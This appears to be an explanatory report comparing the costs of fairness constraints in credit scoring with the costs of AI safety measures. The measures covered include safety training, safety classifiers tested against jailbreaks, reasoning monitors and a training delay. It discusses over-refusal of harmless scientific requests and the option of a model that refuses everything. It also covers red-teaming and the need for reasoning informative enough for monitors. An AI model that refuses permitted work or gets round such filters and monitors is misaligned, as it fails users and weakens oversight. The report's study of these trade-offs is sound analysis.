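With δ at 5%, the limit after 60 models is 11%. If the best gap so far is 15 points, the lender can be confident that one more model would reduce it by no more than 1.7 points on average. The true average reduction in the example is 0.013 points, far below that guaranteed maximum. Proving that the expected reduction is below 0.1 points would take about 1,550 models, although the true figure gets that low after about 10. At $100 a model, the proof would cost $155,000. In the researchers' tests, the method generally trained tens of models more than necessary, and it did worse on mortgage data.

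### How much retraining helped

The tests used three public data sets covering mortgage applications in New York, employment in Alabama, and personal income. Hays and colleagues trained logistic regressions, random forests and gradient boosting models on samples of 3,000 people, and measured the gap between white people and everyone else.

After about 60 models, each additional model was expected to narrow the gap by only hundredths of a percent. In several tests, the gains were already tiny after fewer than 10 models. The largest and smallest gaps often differed by about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%.

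However, the most extreme models were rare. On the mortgage data, the gradient boosting models had an average gap of 19.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the smallest gap among 60 models would be about 16.4 points, so choosing that model would leave most of the average gap.

Building a fairness constraint into training was more efficient. On the same data, it lowered the average gap of logistic regressions from 30.0 to 24.1 points, while accuracy fell only from 73.4% to 73.3%. The smallest gap among 60 ordinary logistic regressions would have been about 25 points.

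The statistical guarantee should fail in at most 5% of searches, but it failed in 16% to 38% of searches on the employment data. It never failed for ordinary models on the mortgage data. Limited test data can make a model look fairer than it is, and the guarantee depends on the assumption that this error follows a regular pattern as the search goes on. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to the artificial set-up of their tests. A lender that relied on the guarantee in court might still have to show that the assumption held for its own models.

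The $165 works out to about $0.00004 per model, at $0.05 per hour for each processor core. Real lenders may have millions of records and thousands of inputs, so their models cost more to train. Hays and colleagues also expect models trained on more data to vary less, which would make each attempt less useful. Still, a model that took 100 cores an hour to train would cost $5 at that price, and 60 of them would cost $300. Staff time for checking and approving models probably costs more than the computing, and Upstart cited operational costs when it limited the use of its stronger search.

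### Running times of interpretable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 public data sets. It tested nine methods for predicting a number, on 137 data sets, and seven for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as default, on the other 79. Each method ran on a single processor core and had at most five minutes to train its final model.

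Explainable boosting machines, which give each input its own curve, were the most accurate at predicting numbers. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close behind, and plain linear models did worst. On yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods performed about equally well. A data set's size and other traits did not predict which method would do best on it, so a lender has to try several, which takes more computing.

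The methods differed more in speed. Optimal sparse decision trees, which aim for the best possible small tree, took about 100 times as long to train as ordinary decision trees. They were no more accurate, and perhaps slightly less so, but they had far fewer branches to read. An additive model built from neural networks was even slower.

Even after a hundredfold increase, five minutes on one core costs less than half a cent at the price Hays and colleagues paid. The 100 minutes that Billa and colleagues allowed for finding a method's best settings would cost about 8 cents. The extra time matters more on data sets so large that the search can't finish. The benchmark doesn't include a complex model such as XGBoost, so it can't show how much accuracy or time a lender would gain or lose by switching from one.

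### Why the best small tree is hard to find

Suppose a lender knows 20 yes-or-no facts about each borrower and wants a decision tree with three questions per borrower. The lender has 20 choices for the first question, 19 for each of the two that can come second, and 18 for each of the four that can come third, which makes 20 × 19² × 18⁴, or about 758 million possible trees. A fourth question raises the number to about 5 billion billion.

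An ordinary decision tree algorithm avoids this problem by choosing the best question at each step, as gradient boosting does, instead of comparing whole trees. For three levels, it considers only 20 + 2 × 19 + 4 × 18 = 130 options.

This shortcut can miss a good tree. Suppose farmers tend to default on loans with monthly payments, and people with steady wages tend to default on loans with one payment a year. The borrower's job and the payment schedule may then predict default well together but not separately. An algorithm that evaluates one question at a time would have no basis for choosing a question about either.

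The shortcut does less harm in gradient boosting, where a model with 1,000 trees can work well even if many of its questions are poor choices. A tree with only seven questions needs all of them to be well chosen, so an algorithm has to search for a good combination.

Optimal tree software avoids checking every tree by skipping all the ways of completing a partial tree when it can prove that none would beat the best tree found so far. Newer versions also use a complex model to guide the search. The version in the benchmark fits a gradient boosting model of 20 to 40 trees before it searches for the optimal tree.

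Once the lender has a small tree, using it takes very little computing. The ordinary trees in the benchmark require at most six checks per case, while Zhao and Cochran's XGBoost model for credit bureau data could require almost 9,900 per applicant.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) by passing numbers through layers of neurons. Weights determine how strongly each neuron affects others. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost every weight is nonzero, so tracing how the model reached an answer means following a huge number of connections.

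Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most connections are missing. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 remained.

Researchers trained weight-sparse models on Python code and looked for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same overall performance. For example, one model used a circuit with only nine connections to choose the right closing quotation mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

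The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use. One reason is that graphics chips are designed to multiply large blocks of numbers. According to Gao and colleagues, the H100, a common chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on other work. If the software keeps the zeros in the blocks, the chip uses most of its operations to multiply by zero. If the software skips the zeros, it has to use the slower part of the chip. Training also wastes computing on neurons that stop doing anything useful.

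Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Interpreting three circuits by hand took them about a day each. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists the limit on model size and the amount of computing required as problems.

### Cheaper designs

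Newer designs limit how many features or neurons are active at once instead of removing weights. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the ParityTransformer. Before each block of neurons, this model represents its current state using a few features from a very long list. The block receives only this representation, so researchers can see its entire input. Storing the list for every layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each feature from its number in the list when needed.

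A ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion weights needed 20 billion tokens of training text, 6.7 times as many as the 3 billion used to train a dense model that performed about as well. Each token also took 1.2 times as long to process, so training took about eight times as much computing. A smaller version, with about 200 million weights, needed 9.4 times as many tokens and took 1.5 times as long to process each one, which comes to about 14 times the computing. Mack and colleagues give a range of 8 to 14 times for the larger size, but the upper figure matches their results for the smaller one. These models are tiny by current standards, so the extra computing needed for a large one could be different.

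Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models on children's stories and let only a few neurons per layer be active at a time. Cutting that number from 64 to 8 required layers about 2.3 times as wide for the same performance, but the model with 64 active neurons was already sparse. The main sparse model's layers had eight times as many neurons as those of a dense model with equal performance. Its neurons were also much easier to describe. When an AI system used a description of a neuron to predict when that neuron would be active, its predictions were correct 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense model.

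Steerling-8B is the largest public language model designed to be interpretable, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026). It has about 8 billion weights and passes information through a layer of named concepts. Guide Labs, the company that trained it, reports in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. The paper disputes the assumption that interpretability carries a penalty, and argues that it can improve along with capability as models grow.

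That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, because the other models differed from Steerling-8B in training data and methods as well as design. LLaMA2-7B, one of the models it beat, dates from 2023, and training methods have improved since. A fair baseline would be a dense model that Guide Labs trained with the same data, computing and care.

A readable model isn't necessarily easy to correct. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested methods of this kind on Steerling-8B and a conventional model, and concluded that the methods could not correct the models' errors.

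### Costs paid once and costs paid on every use

A firm pays for training once per version of a model, but it pays for running the model every time someone uses it. The total extra cost of a constraint is

extra training cost + (extra cost per use × number of uses)

Suppose a dense language model costs $1 million to train and $0.001 per answer to run. The table compares it with two interpretable models of equal ability. The first costs eight times as much to train. It costs 1.2 times as much to run, assuming the larger ParityTransformer is slowed as much in use as in training. The second costs 100 times as much to train and to run, which is the low end of the range for models whose weights are mostly zero.

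| | Extra training cost | Extra running cost, 10 million answers | Extra running cost, 10 billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times the training, 1.2 times the running | $7 million | $2,000 | $2 million |
| 100 times the training and running | $99 million | $990,000 | $990 million |

When a model has few users, almost all of the extra computing goes into training, which the firm must repeat each time it replaces the model. As use grows, the training is spread over more answers, but the extra computing needed to run the model keeps growing. The developer of a popular chatbot therefore has more reason to worry about a slow model, or about safety filters that run on every answer, than about a longer training run.

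For a lender, searching for a fairer model is mostly a one-off cost. If retraining produces a model of the same type and size as the old one, the new model costs no more to run. A lender that updates its model every month has to repeat the search each time, but even at $300 a search, that comes to only $3,600 a year.

Better software might make sparse language models more efficient to run. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) made more than 99% of the values in part of a language model zero with little effect on its performance. They also wrote software that uses those zeros to speed up processing and reduce energy use. Their aim was efficiency, and they don't show that the resulting models are easier to understand.

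A developer could also avoid the extra computing at run time by giving users a dense model and studying a sparse one trained to imitate its internal workings. Gao and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a piece of text and transferred the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. They suggest building such copies for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because copying everything a leading model does would take too much computing.

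## What safety measures cost developers of large language models

Language models built to be interpretable need many times more computing than ordinary ones, but other safety measures have burdened developers much less. A filter that Anthropic described in January 2026 adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a model. Safety training can reduce a model's abilities by widely varying amounts. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that one set of training examples halved a model's average score on reasoning tests, while another lowered it by about a ninth. Estimates of lost time and revenue are much rougher.

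### The alignment tax

A safety cost is the capability, computing, revenue or time a developer gives up to make an AI system safer. Researchers have long called the loss of capability the "alignment tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of it, in 2021. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the newer term "safety tax" for the same loss, and cites an early study in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

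*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax for models that reason. If J is a model's score on reasoning tests, then

safety tax = J(before safety training) − J(after safety training)

and the tax is zero if the score rises. This is the price of a constraint, with the model just before safety training as the baseline.

Comparing a model's scores before and after safety training can hide a loss in performance, just as comparing a fairer lending model with an untuned one can. If a developer mixes maths problems into the safety training, the maths score may rise. The measured tax would then be zero, even though the maths problems alone would have raised the score further.

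### Safety training and reasoning scores

Huang and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. Their main model, s1.1-32B, is a version of the open model Qwen-32B-instruct with extra training in reasoning. They trained it to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples from one of two data sets, DirectRefusal or SafeChain. Every DirectRefusal example has the same short reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning.

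The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a US maths competition (AIME24), hard science questions (GPQA) and a set of 500 maths problems (MATH500). The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer, as judged by another AI model.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
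| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average score by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered the score by 7.1 points, nearly a third of the gain from reasoning training, and left harmful answers almost twice as common as in the original Qwen model.

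The SafeChain loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the 10-point fall there amounts to three questions, yet it accounts for almost half of the fall in the average. If every question in the three tests counts equally, accuracy fell by about 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.

SafeChain had different effects on two other models. It lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a model called LIMO32B, it lowered the score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety data does less damage when it resembles a model's own writing.

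The training itself was cheap, at 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics chips. Almost all of the cost was lost ability.

DirectRefusal may have done so much damage because it taught the model to reason briefly about everything, including maths. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability, so short reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

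Researchers have since tried several ways to reduce the loss. One method freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training. Another uses examples that prompt a model to use its existing safety knowledge. *SAVeR²* first trains the model to reason about whether a request is safe, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that software can check. The 2025 survey found that some earlier methods had reduced the loss but not eliminated it.

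These experiments are a poor guide to the loss at a leading developer. Huang and colleagues added safety training as a separate last step, using one small data set, whereas DeepSeek reported improving its R1 model's harmlessness and reasoning in the same final stage. A loss measured with a crude method is best read as an upper limit, as with fairer credit models.

### Filters that check every answer

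A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate model that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The classifier is meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's own safety training. Anthropic's first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in its tests from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one version of Anthropic's safety classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The paper also reports that this version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. This increase was not statistically significant.

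In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared three newer designs with their own version of the old one. They paid people to look for jailbreaks and counted an attack as a serious weakness if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing (old design = 100) | Share of users' requests refused | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
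|---|---|---|---|
| Old: separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| A small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| A probe checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

Most of the savings come from running the larger classifier less often. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about a third of a unit. The small one runs on every exchange and passes on about 10% of them, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. A probe uses almost no compute because it applies a simple formula to numbers that the protected model has already calculated. It passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, for a total of 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

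Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company describes the new design's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% for the old design, which makes the drop about a third.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the new filter ran on real traffic without blocking anything. That would be 5,000 refusals in every 10 million requests, though some of those requests may have deserved refusal. The refusals are probably concentrated among certain users. In a separate test, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may be refused far more often than average.

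In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable, so up to 5% got at least some of their answers from the weaker model. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because an answer from a weaker model is better than a refusal and a session can contain many requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first.

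### Reasoning that a monitor can read

Another safeguard is to have a monitor, usually a second AI model, check a reasoning model's written steps for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the steps contain the relevant information. Longer reasoning tends to cost more, so a developer may have to pay more for every answer to keep the reasoning informative.

For example, a large model might need 1,000 tokens of reasoning to answer a question, at $10 per million tokens. A smaller model might answer equally well using 6,000 tokens, at $2.50 per million. Switching to the smaller model would raise the price of an answer from 1 cent to 1.5 cents, and the monitor would have six times as much text to check. These prices are invented, but a developer could measure real ones by comparing equally capable models.

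*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that training a model on problems with checkable answers can make its reasoning more informative even when that isn't the goal, so developers may get part of the benefit without extra work. However, using longer texts in training sometimes improved the model's performance but reduced this gain. In those cases, a developer that wanted the most informative reasoning would have to accept a less capable model. Reasoning was also less informative on harder tasks, where people are less able to check the answer.

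*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) instead trains models to include more information about their eventual output in their reasoning. In models whose reasoning had become uninformative, for instance because earlier training had compressed it, the method restored much of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three safety benchmarks. Developers do this training once per model, which makes it more attractive for a heavily used model than a method that lengthens every answer.

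### A six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay.

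Amodei considers six weeks a long time to pause pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him pointing out that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects.

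The delay may postpone dangerous AI capabilities by much less time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start in January with better methods than it had in November.

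A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it recurs. Anthropic also said that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model in research to improve later models' capabilities. The table gives the group's median estimates of the effects of keeping such waiting periods in force throughout the coming period of rapid progress. Amodei proposed the longer waiting period for legislation.

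| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland describes these estimates as highly uncertain. They also do not measure the cost to Anthropic, which depends on how much later it can sell its next model. A six-week delay could cost the company six weeks of sales from that model even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. Those three days are also not the whole benefit, since the delay was meant to improve security and alignment.

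Skipping such precautions can also delay developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause training. A fair baseline for a planned delay therefore includes the risk of an unplanned one, just as a lender's baseline includes the risk of a lawsuit.

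### Revenue from delayed and withdrawn models

Developers publish little about the sales they lose to safety measures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but gives no amount. He has a reason to stress such sacrifices in an essay about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October share prospectus as playing down its willingness to accept real costs for safety, which the company has a reason to do when it sells shares.

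Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*), or about $885 million a week. If its next model would raise sales by 10% but launches six weeks late, the company would lose or postpone roughly $530 million in revenue. The 10% is a guess, and the delay might be shorter.

The clearest case of a withdrawn model came in June 2026, when Anthropic took Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, offline days after Fable 5's release. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company did so to comply with a government directive to keep foreign nationals from using them. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored both models.

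Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar actions could damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warns of "material revenue losses" from an earlier dispute, in which the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models.

Billing data gives a rough upper limit on the sales Anthropic lost while Fable was offline. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a ranking of Anthropic's models by July 2026 spending among businesses that use the payment company Ramp. Fable came third, behind a model with 8.3% of spending. If Fable's share of Anthropic's total revenue was also no higher than 8.3%, each week offline cost at most about $73 million. The loss was probably smaller, because some customers would have switched to another Anthropic model and many had not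 yet adopted Fable. Ramp's customers also may not be typical of Anthropic's customers.

### How safety targets differ from credit constraints

A lender can calculate its adverse impact ratio (AIR) from a list of approvals and can prove that a monotonicity constraint holds for every possible applicant. Some safety measures have similarly clear targets. Anthropic's filter follows written rules about what to block, and the company can count refusals and successful attacks.

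The target of the six-week delay is much vaguer. Amodei describes it as a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. Well-informed engineers could disagree about whether the company has met that standard, and no calculation would settle it. Lifland expects decisions about blocking a model to involve contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

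The success of a safety measure is also harder to observe. Lenders learn within a year or two which borrowers repaid, and the larger credit studies had thousands of defaults to learn from. In more than 1,700 hours, testers made about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's newest filter and found one serious weakness. If they had found serious weaknesses at the same rate as in the old design, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the new filter is safer is therefore only moderately strong.

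Attackers also adapt. No one in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier design, a single method that worked on all the dangerous questions. Experts outside the programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. In lending, by contrast, a borrower's chance of default doesn't depend on how long somebody has studied the lender's model.

### What carries over from lending

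A fair baseline is needed here too, because a percentage reduction depends on the starting figure. The new filter's refusal rate looks 87% lower or about a third lower, depending on which measurement of the old filter is the baseline.

Better methods can also reduce the drawbacks of a safety measure, as they did for fairness constraints. Anthropic cut the computing its filter adds to a model from 23.7% to about 1%. In lending, comparing the drawbacks of two models is fair only if both close the gap between groups equally well. Developers likewise need to check that the safety measures they compare work equally well, which is harder to do. SafeChain reduced a model's ability far less than DirectRefusal did, but it also left far more harmful answers.

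Lenders found that closing the last part of a gap cost much more than closing the first. Safety training may follow the same pattern. On s1.1-32B, training on SafeChain reduced harmful answers by 30 percentage points and lowered reasoning scores by 7 points. Training on DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers by twice as much, 60 points, but lowered reasoning scores by more than four times as much, 31 points. However, the two data sets differ in more than strength, and on LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the science test score by 8 points without reducing harmful answers. The lending result depends on starting from the most profitable cut-off and moving away from it gradually, so it should apply to a filter with an adjustable threshold, but not necessarily to a change in training data.

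A single score can be misleading in both lending and language model safety. Just as a lender can get a perfect AIR by approving everyone, a developer can eliminate harmful answers by building a model that refuses every request.

Developers can't use the losses measured in lending models to predict how much performance a safer language model will lose, because the tasks, constraints and measures are all different. For example, a 2.9% fall in AUC can't be converted into points lost on a reasoning test.

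In principle, the lender's break-even rule, which weighs the gain from a good loan against the loss from a default, also applies to language models, but developers often can't use it. If a harmless answer earns a developer 1 cent and a harmful one does $10,000 of damage, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds about one in a million. A lender can check a 20% default rate to within about 4 percentage points using 400 loans. To be 95% confident that a type of request is harmful less than once in a million times, a developer would need to know the outcomes of about 3 million such requests and find no harm in any of them. For $1 billion of damage, the cut-off is one in 100 billion, which is too small to measure this way, so the developer has to rely on judgement.

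## How competition changes the cost and firms' response to it

A fairness or explainability rule can cost a lender more if its rivals are exempt. In a hypothetical market with two lenders, a rule that makes lenders worse at spotting defaulters lowers a lender's profit by 9.9% if it binds only that lender, and lowers each lender's profit by 6.8% if it binds both. Economic models predict that firms will respond to such rules by, for example, changing their prices or spending less on accuracy. AI developers face a similar problem with safety measures, and US antitrust law limits what they can agree among themselves.

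### Why a lone lender loses more

Suppose 1,000 people want a loan, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. Half apply first to lender A and half to lender B, and anyone refused tries the other lender. Both lenders approve everyone who would repay, and each refuses 60% of the defaulters who apply to it. Their mistakes are independent, so A has the same 40% chance of approving a defaulter whom B refused as any other defaulter.

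Lender A approves 20 of the 50 defaulters who apply to it first and 12 of the 30 whom lender B refused, so it makes 32 bad loans. B also makes 32.

If a rule cuts A's catch rate to 50%, A approves 25 of the 50 defaulters who come to it first and 15 of the 30 whom B refused, or 40 in total. B's bad loans fall to 30, because fewer defaulters come to it after being refused by A. If the rule applies to both lenders, each makes 37.5 bad loans. Each lender also makes 450 good loans, and one default cancels the profit from four of them.

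| | Bad loans, A | Profit, A | Bad loans, B | Profit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 32 | 322 | 32 | 322 |
| Rule binds only A | 40 | 290 (−9.9%) | 30 | 330 (+2.5%) |
| Rule binds both | 37.5 | 300 (−6.8%) | 37.5 | 300 (−6.8%) |

A test on a fixed set of applicants can miss part of A's loss. If the test included only the people who came to A first, the rule would seem to add five bad loans instead of eight and to cut profit by 5.4%. A's application records would include the people B refused, but researchers seldom have such records. Even with them, researchers would overestimate the cost of a rule that applies to both lenders, because B would then refuse fewer defaulters.

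The difference between the two losses depends on the market. Most lenders buy similar credit bureau data, so their mistakes probably overlap. In the second row of the next table, they overlap completely. Both lenders catch the same 60% of defaulters, and the constrained model misses some of those defaulters. The third row adds a third lender, and refused applicants keep trying until someone approves them or all three have refused.

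| Market | Loss if the rule binds one lender | Loss for each if the rule binds all |
|---|---|---|
| Two lenders, independent mistakes | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Two lenders, overlapping mistakes | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Three lenders, independent mistakes | 13.4% | 6.2% |

A lender that is alone in adopting a worse model stands to lose more when it has many rivals or when their models are similar to its own. Suppose lender A and its rival B make many of the same mistakes. B's refusals normally protect only B, because A would refuse the same people. Once A's model gets worse, A approves some defaulters whom both lenders used to refuse, including people B has just refused.

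Voluntary restraint is hard to sustain in such a market. Suppose both lenders in the first example adopt the fairer model and each gains 25 units, perhaps because they avoid a stricter law. The model costs each of them 22 units, so both are better off than before. But if one lender drops the model, its lending profit rises from 300 to 330. Even if it loses the whole 25 units, it ends up 5 units better off than if it had kept the model.

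### A second chance for refused applicants

Competition can also shrink the gap that a fairness constraint is meant to close. *Systemic Fairness* (2023) simulates a lender with varying approval cut-offs, first alone and then alongside a second lender. Adding the second lender narrowed the market-wide gap between two groups in the share of good borrowers who could get a loan.

For example, suppose each of two lenders approves 90% of majority applicants who would repay and 70% of minority applicants who would repay. If the lenders' mistakes are independent and applicants refused by one apply to the other, 99% of the first group and 91% of the second get a loan. The gap is 20 percentage points at each lender but 8 points in the whole market. If both lenders use the same model, a second application doesn't help and the gap stays at 20 points.

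A regulator that checks lenders one at a time would therefore overestimate the number of good borrowers who can't get credit anywhere. But a refused applicant still spends time on a second application and may have to accept a higher interest rate.

### When a fairness rule reduces spending on accuracy

In the two-lender example, the rule changes accuracy by a fixed amount. *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Fu, Aseri and colleagues, 2022) instead lets a lender choose how much to spend on accuracy, for instance by collecting better data. It compares a single cut-off for everyone with equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates for good borrowers across groups.

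Their lender gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1. If the lender spends nothing, good and bad applicants' scores are spread evenly over the whole range. Spending an amount s separates them:

good applicants: spread evenly from γs to 1

bad applicants: spread evenly from 0 to 1 − γs

The number γ measures how much the lender learns from its spending. Fu and colleagues assume γ is lower for the protected group, so the same spending produces less informative scores for that group.

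Suppose γs is 0.4 for the majority and 0.2 for the protected group, and the lender uses a cut-off of 0.6 for everyone. It approves 67% of good majority applicants, whose scores run from 0.4 to 1, and none of the bad ones. In the protected group, it approves 50% of the good applicants and 25% of the bad ones. To meet the equal opportunity rule at the same level of accuracy, it lowers the protected group's cut-off to 0.47. It then approves 67% of that group's good applicants, but also 42% of the bad ones.

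Equal opportunity gives the lender less reason to spend on accuracy. Better scores would let it approve more majority applicants who would repay, but the rule would then require it to lower the protected group's cut-off further and approve more applicants who default. Fu and colleagues prove that the lender never spends more on accuracy under the rule than without it, and that its profit is lower. Less accurate scores also make the lender more cautious about both groups.

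Whether the protected group gains depends on how likely its members are to default. The table applies the model's formulas to a market where one default costs as much as four good loans earn, and 20% of the majority would default. The cost of accuracy is set so that a lender using a single cut-off would choose the accuracy in the example.

| Share approved | Single cut-off | Equal opportunity, 21% of protected group default | Equal opportunity, 25% of protected group default |
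|---|---|---|---|
| Good majority applicants | 67% | 55% | 26% |
| Good protected applicants | 50% | 55% | 26% |
| Bad protected applicants | 25% | 34% | 15% |

At a default rate of 21%, the rule helps good borrowers in the protected group. At 25%, the lender cuts its spending on accuracy by almost half, and good borrowers in both groups do much worse than they would without the rule. The effect reverses at a default rate of about 21.5%.

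The model applies only to risky markets, because it assumes that a lender would at best break even by approving everyone in either group. If one default wipes out the profit from four good loans, at least 20% of borrowers in each group would have to default for this to hold. Default rates in the Philadelphia Fed economists' data were well below that, so the model is better suited to some kinds of subprime lending.

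The single budget for accuracy is another restrictive assumption. Hardt and colleagues argued in 2016 that equal opportunity would encourage lenders to build better models, since lenders would bear the cost of uncertainty about the protected group. Fu and colleagues' model doesn't let a lender respond by buying better data on that group alone. If it did, the model's profit formulas would support Hardt and colleagues' argument. In the example with a 25% default rate, a small improvement in the protected group's scores alone is worth about 11% more to the lender under equal opportunity than under a single cut-off.

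The evidence that lenders learn less about protected groups is also thin. Fu and colleagues trained XGBoost on 3,776 loan applications from the online platform Prosper, and the model's predictions were correct for 73% of men and 65% of women. But accuracy depends on how many people in each group default, so the difference doesn't show that the scores were less informative for women.

Fu and colleagues extend the model to perfect competition, where many identical lenders compete on interest rates until none makes a profit. They find that a stricter fairness rule still lowers spending on accuracy. This result is weaker than the main one because they treat all of the many combinations of interest rate and spending that give zero profit as possible outcomes. Under their cost formula, though, a lender at any of these points could earn a profit by spending a little less on accuracy, so it isn't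 clear why lenders would stay there.

The extension also leaves out applicants who move from one lender to another. In the two-lender example, that movement makes accuracy more valuable. Raising A's catch rate from 50% to 60% prevents five bad loans among applicants who come to A first and another three among those B refused. Competition could therefore encourage spending on accuracy even under a fairness rule.

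### Equal prices for different groups

A lender can also respond to a rule by changing its prices. In *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (2022), Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei study a seller that can charge two groups different prices. They consider rules that limit the gap between the groups in price, the share who buy, how much buyers gain, or how highly non-buyers value the product. They note evidence that Black borrowers pay higher interest on car loans. Their model has only one seller, although *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* cites the paper as a study of a competitive credit market.

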